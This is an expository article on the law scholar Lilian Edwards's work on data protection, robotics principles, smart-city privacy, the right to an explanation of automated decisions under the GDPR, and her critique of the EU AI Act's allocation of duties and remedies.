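# Lilian Edwards on regulating algorithms and the EU AI Act

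## Edwards's career and early work on privacy and robots, to 2016

Lilian Edwards is a Scottish scholar of internet law, best known for her work on regulating automated decisions and artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on the makers and users of certain AI systems. Newcastle University's *Staff Profile* dates her involvement with law and AI to 1985, when the field mostly meant expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to the facts of a case. The internet became her main subject from about 1996. In *Lilian Edwards*, a biographical note for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, she listed her research topics as online content, the liability of internet providers, jurisdiction and privacy, with AI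 and law and "(slightly bizarrely) family law" as continuing interests.

Edwards worked at the University of Strathclyde from 1986 to 1988 and at Edinburgh from 1989 to 2006. She then held chairs at Southampton, Sheffield and, from late 2010, Strathclyde again. In 2018 she moved to Newcastle as Professor of Law, Innovation and Society. She is now emerita there and directs Pangloss Consulting, according to Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025). The University of Glasgow's *Professor Lilian Edwards* page lists her as an honorary professor in the School of Law, which houses CREATe, a research centre that published some of her work on smart cities.

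Her textbook, *Law, Policy and the Internet*, came out in 2018 and grew out of an earlier series called *Law and the Internet*. Edinburgh Law School's *Book Launch* describes a second edition (2026), edited with Lachlan Urquhart and Catalina Goanta, that puts more weight on AI and platforms. Her other projects are less conventional for a lawyer. She co-chairs GikII, a yearly series of workshops on law, technology and popular culture, co-edited the essay collection *Future Law* with Burkhard Schafer and Edina Harbinja, and for years wrote a chatty blog under the name Pangloss. Behind these lies a view about method. Edwards told Solicitors Journal that lawyers cannot understand a technology's impact from statutes and cases alone, because popular fiction often captures what people fear or want from it. Her example was "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everything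 a person does moves a public rating. She does not treat such stories as forecasts. They give students and policymakers a quick way into an abstract problem, and they show regulators where the public is uneasy. (*Black Mirror*'s avatars of the dead later became a research topic of her own.)

### Data protection law and the data trust

Edwards's arguments rely on a few terms from data protection law, which she set out in a 2016 lecture, *Privacy, the Internet of Things and Smart Cities*. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, who is called the data subject. This definition passed unchanged from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive into the GDPR. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and it needs a legal ground for doing so. The best-known ground is consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed. A controller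 can also rely on the needs of a contract, a task in the public interest, or its own "legitimate interests" where the data subject's interests and rights do not outweigh them. The GDPR adds rights for individuals, including limits in Article 22 on solely automated decisions.

Well before the GDPR, Edwards doubted that this scheme worked. In a conference paper, Edwards (2003) argued that laws and voluntary codes could not be enforced across a global network and gave consumers little confidence. She also criticized P3P, a technical standard that let browsers check a website's privacy policy against the user's preferences. Her alternative drew on the common law trust, in which a trustee holds property and must manage it for someone else's benefit. On this view, a company that holds its customers' data resembles a trustee and has duties to the people the data describes.

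The fuller version, Edwards's 2004 article *Reconstructing Consumer Privacy Protection On-line*, added a "privacy tax" on the profits of companies that collect and process data. She drew on the work of William Fisher of Harvard, who had proposed an alternative payment scheme for copyright holders in response to music file-sharing. The tax would fund public enforcement, privacy-protecting technology for individuals, and no-fault compensation for a set of identified privacy harms. In return, companies would have less data protection paperwork.

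Edwards used spam as an example when she looked back on the idea in 2025. Three unwanted emails do a person almost no damage, so nobody sues and the sender carries on, but the total harm across millions of people is considerable. A common fund avoids this problem because victims don't have to prove fault or find a lawsuit worth the trouble. It would still have been difficult to decide which harms belonged on the list and what each was worth.

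The proposal won the Barbara Wellbery Memorial Prize in 2004, but later versions of the data trust differed from it by putting an independent intermediary between people and the companies that want their data. Policymakers also became interested in "data altruism", where people donate data, often medical data, to good causes. The EU gave this a legal form in its Data Governance Act. Edwards told Solicitors Journal in October 2025 that she had seen very little evidence of it producing transformative projects or lasting intermediaries. She no longer thinks data trusts in the legal sense are the way forward, because they are hard to explain and set up, and they get stuck in arguments about whether data is property.

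She still has the same aim but no longer relies on a trust to achieve it. Her preferred example is now the Uber drivers organised by James Farrar and Worker Info Exchange, who used apps to collect their own trip data when the company would not explain their pay, then used the data to bargain together. They did not need a trust deed to do this. But they had a shared, employer-like opponent and a direct interest in the outcome, which recipients of spam lack, so the example is less useful for addressing the small, scattered harms that prompted the idea.

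Her view of European data protection law has also softened. In 2004 she called it outdated and unsuited to a world of multinational companies. By 2025 she thought the GDPR was "still fit for purpose" and a sensible manual of good practice, though undermined by weak enforcement and the unsolved problem of sending data abroad. She was already criticising enforcement in 2003, and it has been the most consistent theme in her writing on privacy.

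### Robots as products

In September 2010 two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together roboticists, artists, social scientists and others to discuss robots in society. Edwards took part as a legal expert. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), she described coming back reeling from "exhaustion, information overload, cognitive frenzy and sugar rush", and gave an early version of the rules the group had worked on. The committee's final version had five rules, as Pangloss (2011) reported in *Return of the Robots! and Hay on Wye Festival!*. The group put them online in 2011. The journal version, *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), has 14 authors, including Edwards.

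The group began with fiction, in this case Isaac Asimov's three laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues objected that no robot could know every way a person might come to harm. Their more important complaint was that Asimov addressed the wrong party. His laws tell robots how to behave, whereas real law has to bind the humans who design, sell and use them. Hence the five principles, in outline:

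1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
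4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues considered robots products, so they wanted them to go through standards and testing before sale, as household appliances and children's toys already do. This view also makes privacy a matter of design. A care robot might usefully watch a frail person around the clock and send the data to a hospital, but its designers have to weigh that against the person's right to privacy and to refuse treatment, for instance by limiting how long the data is kept or fitting an off-switch. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into their robots, a step beyond what existing law required.

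Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but not for each dog or cat, and the group thought robots should be registered in the same way as cars. A register would give an injured person somewhere to start, but it would not settle who was at fault, since a designer and a user might share liability when a modified robot goes wrong. The group also stated that a robot "is never legally responsible for anything". One of its members, the roboticist Winfield (2010), was slightly more cautious at the time. He wrote that law cannot bind a robot, since a robot is not a person, but he limited the claim to "the foreseeable future".

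The main objection, made by Prescott (2017) in *Robots are not just tools*, starts close to that qualification. He argued that the principles assume too easily that we know the limits of future robotics. He accepted that most robots are little more than tools now, but argued that new ones may combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities we associate with living things. He also pointed to evidence that people treat robots as more than tools even when they are plainly machines.

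Joanna Bryson, another of the 14, replied in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017) that the principles were partly a design specification for the sort of robot that a manufacturer could sell in Britain as an ordinary legal product, and were not written for every conceivable robot. This is a good answer to the worry about future machines, because it turns a claim about what robots are into a decision about what companies may build. It is a weaker answer to the worry about attachment. If people bond with a robot that they already know is a machine, telling them so again will not protect them, so protection has to come from the ban on exploiting users. Boden and colleagues had found that principle the hardest to express and admitted that putting it into practice needed more thought.

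Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised another problem. If humans are responsible agents and robots are not, then each robot that takes over a person's work replaces someone responsible with something that is not. A register identifies a person to sue, but it cannot supply the judgment a human carer would have used on the spot. British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, nevertheless incorporates the principles.

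### Why consent fails in a smart city

Robots were one example of a wider change in which ordinary objects acquired sensors and network connections. When Glasgow won public funding to become a "smart city", Edwards began to study how this Internet of Things affected privacy. She published a long article on the subject, Edwards (2016), in *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities*. She argued that smart cities combine the three greatest current threats to privacy: the Internet of Things, "big data" and cloud storage. Public-private partnerships make these threats worse because they can leave private companies owning both the infrastructure and the data.

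Consent already worked poorly on ordinary websites, because people mostly do not read the terms, do not understand them if they do, and have no real alternative to accepting. Edwards, McAuley and Diver (2016), in *From Privacy Impact Assessment to Social Impact Assessment*, explained why consent is even harder to obtain for connected objects. Their designers want them to go unnoticed, and many have no screen to show a notice or keyboard to answer it. The buyer of a smart thermostat can at least look up its privacy policy, though often only after paying for it, while a passenger on a smart transport system usually has no chance to agree and no other provider to choose.

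A controller that cannot get consent may be able to rely on legitimate interests instead. Edwards and her co-authors disliked this ground because the public cannot easily see when a company is relying on it, and because it invites abuse where enforcement is weak. Under the EU's e-Privacy Directive, as Edwards read it in her lecture, certain location data and information stored on a user's "terminal equipment" require prior consent, with no substitute ground, even though these include some of the cases where consent is hardest to get. It is also unclear what counts as the user's terminal equipment. A phone plainly does, but she wondered about a shared driverless taxi or a smart escalator.

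Data collected for one purpose can also be kept and used for another. Edwards's example was London's Oyster travel card. Passengers who accepted the card to catch a bus had not really agreed to let the police use their data. In 2006 the *Guardian* reported that police had asked for passengers' personal information 243 times and got it 229 times. By February 2012, London's transport authority had counted 22,000 requests from the Metropolitan Police since 2008.

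Edwards suggested several lines of research and reform, including a mandatory privacy impact assessment, a study of a system's risks before use, for the smart city as a whole. A voluntary EU scheme for radio-frequency tags had, anecdotally, attracted little interest from industry. She also suggested "sticky" consent, where people set their preferences once and software applies them as they move about. She wanted laws on algorithmic transparency and, at least in part, a move away from consent as the main way of legitimating data use. Sticky consent still relies on individual choice, so a mandatory assessment looks more effective on a bus or a street, where people can refuse only by staying at home.

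Her work with McAuley and Diver extended that approach from privacy to a wider social impact assessment, which would begin when a product was still a business idea. They described a project that counted bus passengers with video cameras and image-processing software because this was quick to install. A switch under each seat would have been anonymous, more reliable and cheaper in the long run. In such cases, someone with a budget and a deadline has already made the damaging choice before a privacy engineer sees the system. Their proposed assessment also covered discrimination by algorithms, energy use and the effects of failure on vulnerable people. In the same year, Edwards and Urquhart (2016) argued in *Privacy in public spaces* that people can reasonably expect some privacy even in public social media posts, which British police were collecting and analysing with little legal control.

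Edwards wrote in *Kicking off our Research Blog series under the Business Models theme* that the smart cities project had to some extent "kick started" her interest in algorithmic transparency. In the 2016 lecture she listed a stronger right to such transparency among the possible solutions, but a year later she and Michael Veale published an article arguing that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy.

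## The case against relying on a right to an explanation, 2017 onwards

The article entered a dispute that was about a year old. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in a short workshop paper that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation of decisions that algorithms made about them, and the press took up the idea. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered that no such right existed, because the legislators had left it out of the binding text. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles then defended a version of the right, based on the GDPR's requirement to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". They wanted courts to read that phrase flexibly, so that people would learn at least enough to use their other rights.

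Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, agreed with the doubters that the text offered "shaky foundations", but their main argument would hold even if Goodman and Flaxman had been right about the law. They thought an explanation would be hard to get, hard to use, and often not what the person harmed needed. They were writing about machine learning, where software derives patterns from past examples instead of following rules that someone wrote, so there may be no readable logic to disclose.

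### The legal hurdles

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its main remedy is to stop the decision or bring in a human to review it.

The word "solely" excludes most of the systems people worry about, because software that affects someone's liberty or benefits usually advises an official, who then signs off. Edwards and Veale asked when nominal human involvement amounts to none. Psychologists have documented "automation bias", in which people give a computer's advice too much weight or too little.

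The GDPR also leaves unclear what counts as a "decision". A machine-learning model normally produces a classification or an estimate, which a person or another program then acts on. Suppose a model rates a woman as 75% more likely than average to belong to a certain group, and people in that group tend to be bad at repaying debts. It is hard to say whether that rating is already a decision about her. The GDPR adds only that a decision "may include a measure". It is nearly as vague about "significant" effects, for which it gives two examples: automated credit refusals and online recruitment.

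Article 15(1)(h) looked like a better route to an explanation. It lets people ask a controller for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences. A similar right had existed since 1995, though hardly anyone used it. Wachter and her co-authors thought it covered only a general account of how a system works. Edwards and Veale replied that people use this right after a controller has processed their data, so it could cover the reasons for a particular decision. They also thought it might reach partly automated decisions, because the text says it applies "at least" to the fully automated decisions covered by Article 22. No European court had settled either point.

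Both articles were weakened because the GDPR often puts contentious matters in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not normally bind anyone. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The controller must then offer safeguards, including human review and a chance to contest the result. Only recital 71 adds an explanation to that list. Oddly, people therefore gain a right to an explanation only after losing the stronger right to stop the processing.

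Recital 63 says that access should not harm a company's trade secrets or intellectual property, though a company cannot refuse all information on this ground. The 1995 law had a similar exception, and Edwards and Veale suspected that it explained why so few people had used the right.

They then tried these rules on well-known scandals. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had reported in 2016 that software used in US courts to predict reoffending was biased against black defendants. The scores were nominally advisory, so Article 22 would not have applied. (The GDPR also leaves policing to a separate directive.)

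The other case fails almost every later test. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard published a study of the adverts that Google's AdSense delivered alongside searches for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites. On one site, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. No human chose these adverts, so the process was solely automated. But nobody had to click on them, and it is hard to call one advert a significant decision about one reader. The pattern of adverts harmed a racial group, whereas data protection law gives rights to individuals. Sweeney might have tried the special rules on sensitive data such as race, but she would have had to show that the system had used race itself and not ordinary signals that correlate with it, and to show that she would have needed the very explanation she was claiming.

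In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that became the European Data Protection Board in 2018, published draft guidance on automated decisions. IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making?* reported that the guidance accepted that advertising could have a significant effect on minorities or vulnerable adults, such as someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for online gambling. In *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, Veale and Edwards (2017) welcomed the guidance's attention to bias and to groups, but thought the regulators sometimes seemed to be making new rules instead of interpreting the old ones. They found that the guidance only partly clarified the right to an explanation and perhaps added some confusion.

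### Explaining a refused loan

The technical half of the 2017 article is about what an explanation could contain. In a hypothetical case, a machine-learning system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £24,000 and has lived at her address for eight months.

A *model-centric* explanation describes the whole system and is the same for everyone. It might cover the lender's purpose, the past loans used for training, the model's accuracy, any tests for bias, and roughly which factors matter most. The applicant learns that income and a settled address count, but she does not learn why she failed. A *subject-centric* explanation starts from her own application, and Edwards and Veale distinguished four kinds:

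- Sensitivity-based: which changes to her data would have reversed the result?
- Case-based: which past borrowers in the training data most resemble her?
- Demographic-based: what do the people who got the same result have in common?
- Performance-based: how confident is the model, and does it make more mistakes with people like her?

There are also two ways to produce an explanation. A *decompositional* method works from the model's internal parts, such as the weights in a neural network. A *pedagogical* method submits many slightly altered copies of the application without looking inside the model, records which ones succeed, and fits a simple rule that approximates the model's decisions. For this applicant, the rule might be that her income in thousands of pounds, plus a quarter of her months at the address, must reach 27. She has 24 + 2 = 26, so another £1,000 of income or four more months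 at the same address would get her the loan.

Edwards and Veale saw promise in combining subject-centric explanations with pedagogical methods. With this approach, a lender would not have to reveal the inner workings of its model, which weakens the trade-secret objection, and an applicant could try out different answers before applying. They thought companies exaggerated the risk of people gaming such a system. A prisoner who takes a course to improve a parole score, for example, has still taken the course.

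The simple rule holds only near this applicant, and it is short only because the example has two variables. LinkedIn said it held over 100,000 variables on each user, many with no obvious human meaning. A simplified rule also has to ignore unusual cases, or it would be as complicated as the original model. People often ask for an explanation because the result looks wrong to them, and it may look wrong because they are unusual. The explanation could then be least accurate for those who most want one. Edwards and Veale admitted that they had no empirical research to test this concern.

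### The transparency fallacy and the alternatives

Even if a lender explains its decision perfectly, the applicant still has to ask for the explanation, understand it, and find the time and money for a challenge. Edwards and Veale feared that explanations would become as empty a formality as online consent. They used the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that a right to an explanation amounts to a remedy.

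Many people also want something other than an explanation. Mario Costeja González, whose case against Google established the EU's "right to be forgotten", wanted the company to stop linking his name to a notice about a debt he had long since repaid. He showed no interest in why the algorithm ranked it so highly. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) added that explanations often arrive too late, since the American risk scores had been biased for years before anyone noticed. One person's explanation is also unlikely to reveal discrimination, which may appear only when someone compares results across all users.

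The argument is weakest when someone is refused a loan, as Edwards and Veale conceded in their 2017 article. If the lender has mistyped the applicant's income, an explanation may be what she needs. The preprint of their 2018 article was also more even-handed than the earlier title suggests. They wrote there that rights-based approaches "deserve a firm place in the toolbox", but objected to relying mainly on individual rights.

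They looked first at two other rights in the GDPR. Erasure, under Article 17, might let people delete their data, but one person's withdrawal would hardly change a trained model. If a model linked fitness-tracker data to a rare illness, everyone in the affected group might have to withdraw their data together, and some would have to disclose the illness to organise this. Data portability, under Article 20, lets people take the data they have provided to another company, perhaps one whose model they prefer. On the Working Party's reading, it does not cover what the first company has inferred about them. People rarely switch energy suppliers, so they seem unlikely to switch companies for a better algorithm. Like a right to an explanation, both rights leave the work to the individual.

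Edwards and Veale had more hope for duties that apply before a system does damage. The most important is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 requires for high-risk processing. By the Working Party's criteria, most machine-learning systems with serious consequences would need one. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller has not reduced, the controller must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. But the controller does not have to publish the assessment. The GDPR's negotiators had also moved an explicit reference to discrimination from the main text to the recitals, and Edwards and Veale feared that companies would simply fill in more forms.

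Their other preventive measure was voluntary certification, which could apply to an algorithm's design, its measured results or the whole organisation using it. Such schemes had a poor record. Certifiers that depend on their members' fees have good reason not to punish them, and TrustE, a privacy seal that many American companies used under the EU–US Safe Harbor agreement, had overlooked serious breaches by its members.

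In their 2018 article, Edwards and Veale put more weight on bodies that could act for people. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a person can authorise an NGO to bring a complaint. Article 80(2) lets countries allow NGOs to complain without waiting for a victim to come forward, which suits group harms much better. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, however, and the British government was reluctant to do so. An NGO would also need to see the model and its data, and Edwards and Veale knew of no British case in which a court had ordered disclosure of the source code of a decision-support system. In a Scottish land-compensation case from 1993, the tribunal doubted a computer's valuation because nobody had explained it properly, and excluded the figure instead of asking for more explanation. Edwards and Veale suggested secure depositories, modelled on those that statistics offices use for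 sensitive data, where outsiders could examine models without taking copies away.

They also found better explanation rights elsewhere. A French law of 2016 covers even algorithms that only assist an official. It requires public bodies to disclose the data used, how the algorithm contributed to the decision and, where appropriate, how much weight each factor carried for the person concerned. It does not apply to private companies. Britain's draft data protection bill contained another advanced version, but it applied to the intelligence services, whose national security exemptions made it unlikely that anyone would ever use it.

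### When a model is itself personal data

The 2017 article also raised the possibility of using the right to erasure against the model itself. A lawyer would normally see a trained model as a company's intellectual property, and the idea that it might also be personal data seemed implausible at first. Veale and Edwards developed the idea with Reuben Binns in *Algorithms that remember* (2018), drawing on computer security research.

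A model trained to learn general patterns can still retain traces of individual records. In a *membership inference* attack, someone tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model's prediction for it has unusually high confidence. If every record came from patients at one clinic, membership alone reveals something about the person's health. In a *model inversion* attack, someone who already knows a few facts about a person uses the model's outputs to infer others.

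Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Veale and colleagues therefore argued that the law might treat a model as personal data if an attacker could realistically recover facts about identifiable people from it. People in the training set could then ask who holds the model and why, object to its use, or ask for their data to be erased, which might require expensive retraining. The company would need a legal ground for keeping or selling the model, and would have to secure it and limit how long it kept it. These duties look more useful than the individual rights, because people rarely know which models contain their data. They would matter particularly where companies sell or publish trained models without the underlying data.

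The argument that some models might be personal data was novel in 2018, but regulators later accepted its central point. In an opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024) found that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and told national authorities to examine claims of anonymity case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data directly from it must be insignificant, as must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Since this opinion, a developer that calls its model anonymous has had to be ready to justify the claim to a regulator.

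In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the test through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have tied the definition of personal data more closely to what each particular holder can do to identify someone. That might have helped companies that hold a model but have no practical means of attacking it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their own position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that this position keeps the existing definition. The position is also meant to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which the campaign group noyb attacked as "digital expropriation" in *AI*. The member states have yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's definition still stands.

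### Which hurdles have fallen

The EU's Court of Justice has removed much of the doubt about what counts as a "decision". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held (C-634/21) that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the Working Party had proposed.

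This makes the "solely" requirement easier to meet too, because a company can no longer avoid Article 22 merely by putting another firm, or a compliant employee, between the score and the customer. But Article 22 still doesn't cover a decision by an official who seriously weighs a score against other evidence, and national courts have to decide how much reliance on a score counts as strong.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court found a genuine right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h). Because that article is binding, the argument over recital 71 now matters much less, and Selbst and Powles turned out to be closer to the law than Wachter and her co-authors. The controller must explain intelligibly the procedure and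 principles it actually applied to the person's data, and a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is the sensitivity-based explanation from 2017. It did not decide whether Article 15(1)(h) also covers partly automated decisions, as Edwards and Veale had hoped it would.

Trade secrets remain an obstacle, though a smaller one. A company that relies on them must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

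Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a decision is not "solely" automated. It covers most listed kinds of high-risk AI, and applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In principle, this right could cover a European version of the risk scores in ProPublica's story, even if a judge makes the final decision. However, other laws can create exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

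People also have to know that AI was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell them, but the May 2026 deal on amending the Act set new dates for that duty (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). These dates were part of a new timetable for the high-risk rules, which SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes.

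Article 22 has not changed so far. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have made it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even where a human could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the member states' first compromise text dropped this change. Britain has already loosened its version of the article.

Sweeney would still struggle to rely on a right to an explanation, because neither ruling makes a pattern of adverts a significant decision about one person, and Article 86 does not list ordinary targeted advertising among its high-risk uses. The Working Party's guidance gives her an argument about vulnerable groups, but she would have to bring it as an individual.

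The two rulings count against one part of the 2017 thesis. Each began with one person's complaint and changed the rules for everyone, so individual rights can have collective effects that Edwards and Veale played down. But the Austrian case concerned a €10 phone contract and took nearly three years in the EU court alone, and most people would have gone to another phone company instead of pursuing it.

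Edwards's own complaint is still about enforcement. She told Solicitors Journal in 2025 that AI does not require a whole new legal architecture, but that Ireland, the main regulator for most big American technology companies in Europe, had been "timid". She thought Britain was going easy on companies because it wanted their investment. Weak enforcement is also a problem for her preferred remedies, since a DPIA has little force if the regulator never reads it. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, regulators must now also judge trade-secret claims. Edwards and Veale had described the same authorities in 2017 as critically underfunded and short of technical staff.

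## The critique of the EU AI Act, 2022 onwards

Edwards and Veale had wanted duties that apply before a system does damage. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which consisted largely of such duties. Edwards examined the draft while on part-time secondment to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body for data and AI policy, and wrote two papers there. *Expert opinion* (2022), dated 31 March, sets out four problems with the draft and a remedy for each. *The EU AI Act* (2022), from April, explains the draft to policymakers unfamiliar with it and criticises it only briefly.

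Edwards welcomed the proposal as the world's first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI from a fundamental rights perspective. She thought it was already too late to change its structure, because the Commission and the member states had put so much work into it. So she was also writing for governments outside the EU, which she hoped would closely examine the Act's faults before copying it.

### How the draft worked

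The draft sorted AI systems by intended use into four bands:

- Unacceptable risk: a few banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and police use of live facial recognition in public places, with major exceptions.
- High risk: AI in certain products that EU safety law already covered, such as toys and medical devices, plus eight listed areas, including education, employment, policing, border control and access to services such as credit and welfare.
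- Limited risk: chatbots, deepfakes, and systems that claim to read emotions or sort people into categories by their physical features. Companies mostly had to tell people what they were dealing with.
- Minimal risk: everything else, from spam filters to video games, under voluntary codes.

Edwards pointed out that nearly all the duties fell on the high-risk band, so the Act's risk categories were not really a sliding scale. She expected the bans to have "rhetorical effect" and little practical application. The ban on facial recognition, for instance, did not cover private security firms or later analysis of recordings.

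For high-risk systems, the Commission borrowed from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's 2008 scheme for product safety. A provider had to meet "essential requirements" on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It could then attach the CE mark familiar from electrical goods and sell the system throughout the EU. Most providers could certify their own systems. An outside body had to check AI in products that already needed outside checks, and some biometric systems if no official technical standard existed.

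The Act's essential requirements are broad, so two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write detailed standards for meeting them. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. It may use another method, but Edwards saw little reason why it would. In practice, a technical committee might decide how much bias a hiring system may show, and she feared that civil society would find these committees hard to influence.

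The text changed considerably before it became law. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, general-purpose AI became one of the main disputes in the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. That December, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter of duties for these models. The Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later amended it.

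### Who is responsible for a system with many makers

"AI is not a dishwasher", Edwards wrote. A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, and the machine changes little after it is sold. An AI system may change with new data or be used for purposes its maker never considered. The draft Act nevertheless put most duties on the provider, as the equivalent of the manufacturer. A deployer, which the draft confusingly called a "user", took on those duties mainly if it made a "substantial modification" to the system.

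In her example, an academic researcher puts a new way of training models online for free. A start-up adopts it for a free machine-learning service. A cloud company then builds the resulting model into software it sells, and a government department buys the software to run a public service. The training and test data come from suppliers around the world, some of whom reveal little about how they compiled it.

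The system may become high-risk only when the department starts using it. By then the department may have no access to the model or its data, no staff who could assess them, and no right under its licence to change anything. The original provider can say it never intended a high-risk use. Some parties in the supply chain have no contract with each other, so the department cannot simply pass its questions back to the original provider.

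General-purpose AI made this problem worse. Edwards warned that if a company used a large language model exactly as its developer intended, and so did not modify it, neither of them might count as the provider of a high-risk system. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, tried to close the gap with draft Article 52a. This made the company that put the model to a high-risk use responsible for certifying it, but not the original developer. Edwards objected that this exempted large suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control the models and have the resources to fix them.

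Edwards proposed sharing responsibility according to who could change what at each stage, as the EU's Court of Justice had begun to do for joint controllers under the GDPR. As a first step, she wanted deployers that use general-purpose AI in a high-risk area to have a legal right to the training or test data. Deployers would also bear responsibility. In disputes over Uber's facial recognition checks on its British drivers, for example, how Uber used the technology mattered as well as how its supplier had built it.

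The final Act only partly addresses this criticism. Under Article 25, a department that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role but has to help. The 2026 amendments make this duty more specific by requiring the original provider to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine.

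But none of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the department with all the duties but without the documents. Even without that sentence, the Act transfers responsibility, whereas Edwards wanted the parties to share it.

The chapter on general-purpose AI addresses her objection to draft Article 52a more directly. Under Article 53, developers of these models must give technical information to the companies that build on them, whatever the eventual use, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 54, developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. For the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious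 incidents. Developers can no longer leave all the legal duties to their customers, as the Council's early text would have allowed. Still, a summary of training data gives far less information than access to it would, and tests for large-scale dangers may not reveal how a model treats applicants for one city's housing benefit.

### The people on the receiving end

The draft used "user" to mean the deployer, so it had no word for the person whose exam the software marked or whose benefits it stopped. Edwards considered this incompatible with the law's aim of protecting fundamental rights. Providers did not have to consult such people before certifying a system, and they had no say in the standards that committees wrote. They also could not complain when something went wrong, although complaints from activists and ordinary people had driven much of the GDPR's enforcement.

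She wanted providers to hear from affected people at the certification stage, perhaps through a standing citizens' jury attached to the EU's AI Board. Under her proposals, civil society groups would get money and technical help to take part in standard-setting. Anyone affected by an AI system could complain about it, whether or not it was high-risk, and organisations could bring cases for groups of people. She also proposed an EU AI ombudsman to gather complaints from national regulators, spot patterns and send the worst to a regulator or court as "super-complaints". The ombudsman would make one weak or captured national authority less of an obstacle.

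Edwards was more doubtful about gathering views through social media, which would attract trolls and favour people who were already loud. She thought it could only supplement other methods. An ombudsman could group complaints, but that would not make an unwilling regulator act on them.

Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint "into account". Under the GDPR, by contrast, a regulator has to tell complainants about progress and the outcome, and they can go to court if it ignores them for three months. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, also describes the Act's rights as limited compared with the GDPR's.

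The legislators' defence, in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". This is plausible for someone who can use data protection or discrimination law, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It is less convincing for people who do not know that an AI system was involved, or whose harm can be seen only across a group. Approved bodies can also sue collectively for consumers under the Act, but this would probably not help people dealing with a welfare office or border police.

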